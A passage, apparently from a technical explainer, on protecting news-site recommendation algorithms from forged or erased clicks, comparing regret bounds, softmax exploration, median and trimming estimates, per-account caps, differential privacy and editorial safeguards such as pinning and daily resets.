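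This guarantee covers only attackers who commit before the recommender picks an item. Rangi and colleagues sketch an extension to attackers who act afterwards, but it requires the operator to know C. They leave open the case of unknown C, and also what a learner can do if a check shows that a reward is false without revealing the true one. A news site is usually in this second position, because a fraud filter can reject a click but can't show what an honest reader would have done. Trusted readers, described earlier, avoid this problem, but their tastes differ from those of other readers.

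### Accepting a small permanent loss

Zuo argues that regret is the wrong measure against an attacker who acts after the pick, because such an attacker can defeat any low-regret algorithm. Zuo instead uses the competitive ratio, the share of the best article's reward that the learner collects. Two simple algorithms bring this ratio as close to 1 as the operator likes, provided C is o(T). They draw on smoothed analysis, which studies how algorithms behave under small random changes to their input, and on a model from behavioural economics in which people choose better options more often but not always.

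Suppose a rule shows each article with a probability proportional to e^(click rate/τ), where τ is a constant. If A and B are the only articles and τ is 0.01, A gets 88% of impressions. The site loses 6% of its possible clicks for as long as it uses the rule, but A is hard to hide. If an insider erases all of A's clicks, A still gets 12% of impressions, and the insider has to erase about 48,000 clicks in 10 million impressions, compared with 32 under the tighter UCB bonus.

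The protection weakens as the pool grows. With A at 4% and 19 other articles at 2%, the operator must lower τ to 0.004 to keep A at about 88% of impressions. An insider can then push A down to 0.04% by erasing only about 140 of its clicks.

### Medians and trimming

To limit the effect of false data, statisticians often replace the average with the median, or trim the data by discarding the highest and lowest values. In their paper on stealthy attacks, Wang and colleagues mention a robust bandit that uses a median-based estimate. Such methods suit rewards like reading time, where a forged value may be absurdly large, but they fail with clicks.

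If fewer than half of an article's impressions draw a click, its median reward is 0. This is true of A, B and nearly every other headline, so the median can't rank them. Trimming the top 5% of A's rewards removes all 400 of its clicks.

Lighter trimming keeps some clicks but doesn't separate fake ones from honest ones, because both have the value 1. Suppose an attacker adds 42 fake clicks to B, and the site trims 1% of rewards from each end. A loses 100 clicks and ends at a rate of 3.06%. B loses 20 of its 82 clicks and ends at 3.10%, so the attack still succeeds.

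A better approach is to divide an article's record into blocks of time and take the median of the blocks' click rates. If the attacker sends all 42 clicks within a few minutes, they fall into one block and barely affect the median. But if the clicks arrive evenly through the day, the median doubles because every block's rate doubles. The blocks must be large, because a block of 100 impressions of B contains only about two honest clicks.

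### Limiting what one account can do

An operator can also limit each account's influence. If each account contributes at most one record per article, the 42 fake clicks must come from 42 accounts. The rule must also cover non-clicks, or one program could make A appear less often by repeatedly reloading the page without clicking. The rule discards little useful information from honest readers, because a reader's tenth view of a headline adds little to the first. However, it depends on the site recognising returning visitors, and someone who isn't logged in can delete the browser's cookies and count as new.

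Differential privacy turns such a cap into a guarantee. This mathematical standard for protecting personal data requires that adding or removing one person's records change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The operator chooses ε and meets the standard by adding random noise. For k people, the factor is at most e^(kε). If the site would otherwise give B the slot with probability 1%, 42 forged accounts could raise that to at most 1.5% if ε is 0.01, and at most 67% if ε is 0.1.

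Differential privacy makes click counts less accurate because it adds noise to them. When each reader adds at most one click, the usual method changes an article's count by about 1/ε on average. With ε at 0.01, that is 100 clicks, and article B has only 40. A site that publishes new rankings every five minutes has to add more noise, because the guarantee must cover all the rankings together. Differential privacy might therefore suit a popular section's weekly totals but not a new story's first hour.

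### Rules that news sites already use

Ordinary editorial rules can limit the harm even when C is unknown. At MSN's settings, an attack that makes the model favour B over A loses the site at most 134,000 clicks (0.67 × 0.02 × 10 million), however many clicks the attacker forges. The bound from He and colleagues is lower only if C is below about 3,500.

Having editors choose the pool of stories reduces the loss further. If the best story in the pool has a 4% click rate and the worst has 3%, the same attack can lose at most 67,000 clicks. Editors also keep out stories they consider false or trivial, a benefit that click counts don't measure. A small algorithmic slot limits how many readers an attack reaches, but it also collects fewer records, so an attacker needs fewer forged clicks to change what it shows.

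Pinning takes a story out of the algorithm's control, and editors can use it to restore an article during an attack. It can also help the attacker if editors choose what to pin using the same click rates as the algorithm. Forged clicks might then persuade them to give a story a better position than the algorithm could.

If the site shows every story 1,000 times before ranking it, B collects about 20 honest clicks, and an attacker needs about 21 fake ones, rather than a few in the first minutes, to make it look as good as A. This minimum doesn't help A if the attack starts after those 1,000 impressions, but a permanent share of random impressions does. At MSN's settings, A gets at least 165,000 of 10 million impressions whatever its click record, and an insider would have to erase about 3,300 clicks to make it look like B. Both rules also give outsiders regular chances to click on a weak story.

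Daily resets, in which the model discards its old records, remove the previous day's forged clicks, much as BARBAR's epochs do. They also raise the total number of forged clicks the model can tolerate. Over ten days with a million impressions each, the √T limit is 1,000 forged clicks a day, or 10,000 in total, compared with 3,160 for a single ten-day run. However, the site has to learn afresh each day, which raises the first term of the bound from 63,000 lost clicks to 200,000.

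A reset at a predictable time also lets attackers wait until they need only a few fake clicks. When A and B have 10,000 impressions each, an attacker needs about 208 fake clicks to bring B level with A. Just after a reset, when each has 100, two are enough. An operator could reduce this risk by gradually giving old records less weight, so that the model is never left with almost no history.
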